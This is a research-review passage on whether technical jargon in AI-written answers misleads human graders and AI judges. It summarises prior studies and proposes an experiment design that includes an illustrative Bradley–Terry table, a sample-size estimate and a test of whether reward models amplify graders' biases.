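Readers don't always admire technical language from an AI. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people compared research abstracts written by humans, written by humans and edited by a language model, or generated by a model. They liked the edited ones best (45%, compared with 27–28% for each of the others). Readers disagreed about technical depth, with some finding an abstract too technical and others praising its balance. Several complained about jargon in the generated abstracts, or about missing details of the results, and the researchers named this theme "Empty Technicality".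 So some readers notice when technical vocabulary adds little substance, at least when they can compare it with something better.

### Graders who know slightly less

The studies of flawed answers provide little evidence on how much the grader's knowledge matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares evaluations of long AI answers by "deep experts" and by "near-experts", who knew the subject less thoroughly. In a follow-up, the experts reviewed cases where their verdict on an answer's relevance differed from that of a language-model judge. After reading the judge's reasons, they could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a reasonable alternative.

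Both groups kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often than deep experts did. The judge had also agreed more with near-experts initially.

This finding should concern companies that match graders to broad fields, because two near-experts may agree with each other and with an AI judge while all three miss something a specialist would see. The companies could then mistake high agreement for quality. However, the experiment did not vary jargon, and relevance is easier to judge than whether a reaction mechanism is right. The near-experts may also have deferred to the judge because its reasons were good.

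### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the jargon in AI answers while holding their correctness fixed and using graders of known competence. Among the closest experiments, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* varied jargon but not correctness, and its graders' knowledge is unknown. JudgeBiasBench tested models instead of people. Danry's and Sun's experiments included bad explanations but no technical versions of them.

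Such an experiment would need questions from several specialised fields, such as chemistry, contract law and statistics. For each question, specialists would write a correct answer and a wrong one in plain language, then a technical version of each that made the same claims. Other specialists would check that the technical terms were used properly and that each wrong answer contained the same error in both versions, because the jargon might otherwise reveal the error or introduce a new one.

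The graders could be chemists, lawyers and statisticians who each judge answers to questions from all three fields, so that each is an expert on some questions and a layperson on others. This is better than comparing experts with a separate group of laypeople, who might also differ in education, patience or research experience. A degree is only a rough guide to competence, so the researchers should also test whether each grader can find the errors in similar answers written in plain language.

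The graders would choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, which could both be plain, both be technical, or differ in style. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula and invented scores to illustrate three possible effects of jargon. In these scores, a plain correct answer is one point higher than a plain wrong one.

| Pair | Jargon makes any answer look better | Jargon also hides errors | Jargon puts graders off |
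|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Both technical | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| Only the correct answer is technical | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Only the wrong answer is technical | 65% | 52% | 87% |

The percentages are how often graders would choose the correct answer. In the first case, jargon adds 0.4 points to any answer. In the second, it adds 0.4 to correct answers but 0.9 to wrong ones. In the third, it subtracts 0.87 points, which matches the rough estimate that a single Prolific grader chose the jargon version 30% of the time.

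The second row distinguishes greater leniency from a poorer ability to tell good answers from bad. If jargon makes all answers look better by the same amount, graders should judge pairs of technical answers as accurately as pairs of plain ones. If it hides errors, they should judge the technical pairs less accurately. These effects would be harder to tell apart in an experiment that used jargon in only one answer of each pair.

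The last column shows that a dislike of jargon can also do harm. It would help graders reject a wrong technical answer, but they would do little better than chance when the correct answer was the technical one. A model trained on their choices might learn to avoid precise terms that its users need.

An experiment would need about 460 independent judgments of each kind of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 65%. Testing whether the fall was eight points larger for laypeople than for experts would take about twice as many judgments of each kind of pair from each group. Both numbers would be somewhat higher if some judgments came from the same person or concerned the same question. An experiment of this size is affordable, although chemists and lawyers would need to be paid more than a dollar for a few minutes' work.

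The researchers should let some graders search the web, as NVIDIA did, to test whether this helps them find the errors.

Finally, the researchers could train a reward model on the graders' choices and give it new pairs of the same kinds. If jargon affected the reward model's choices more than it affected the graders', the training would have amplified the graders' bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* couldn't establish this, because different people graded the training data and the test pairs, and some of the training labels came from models.
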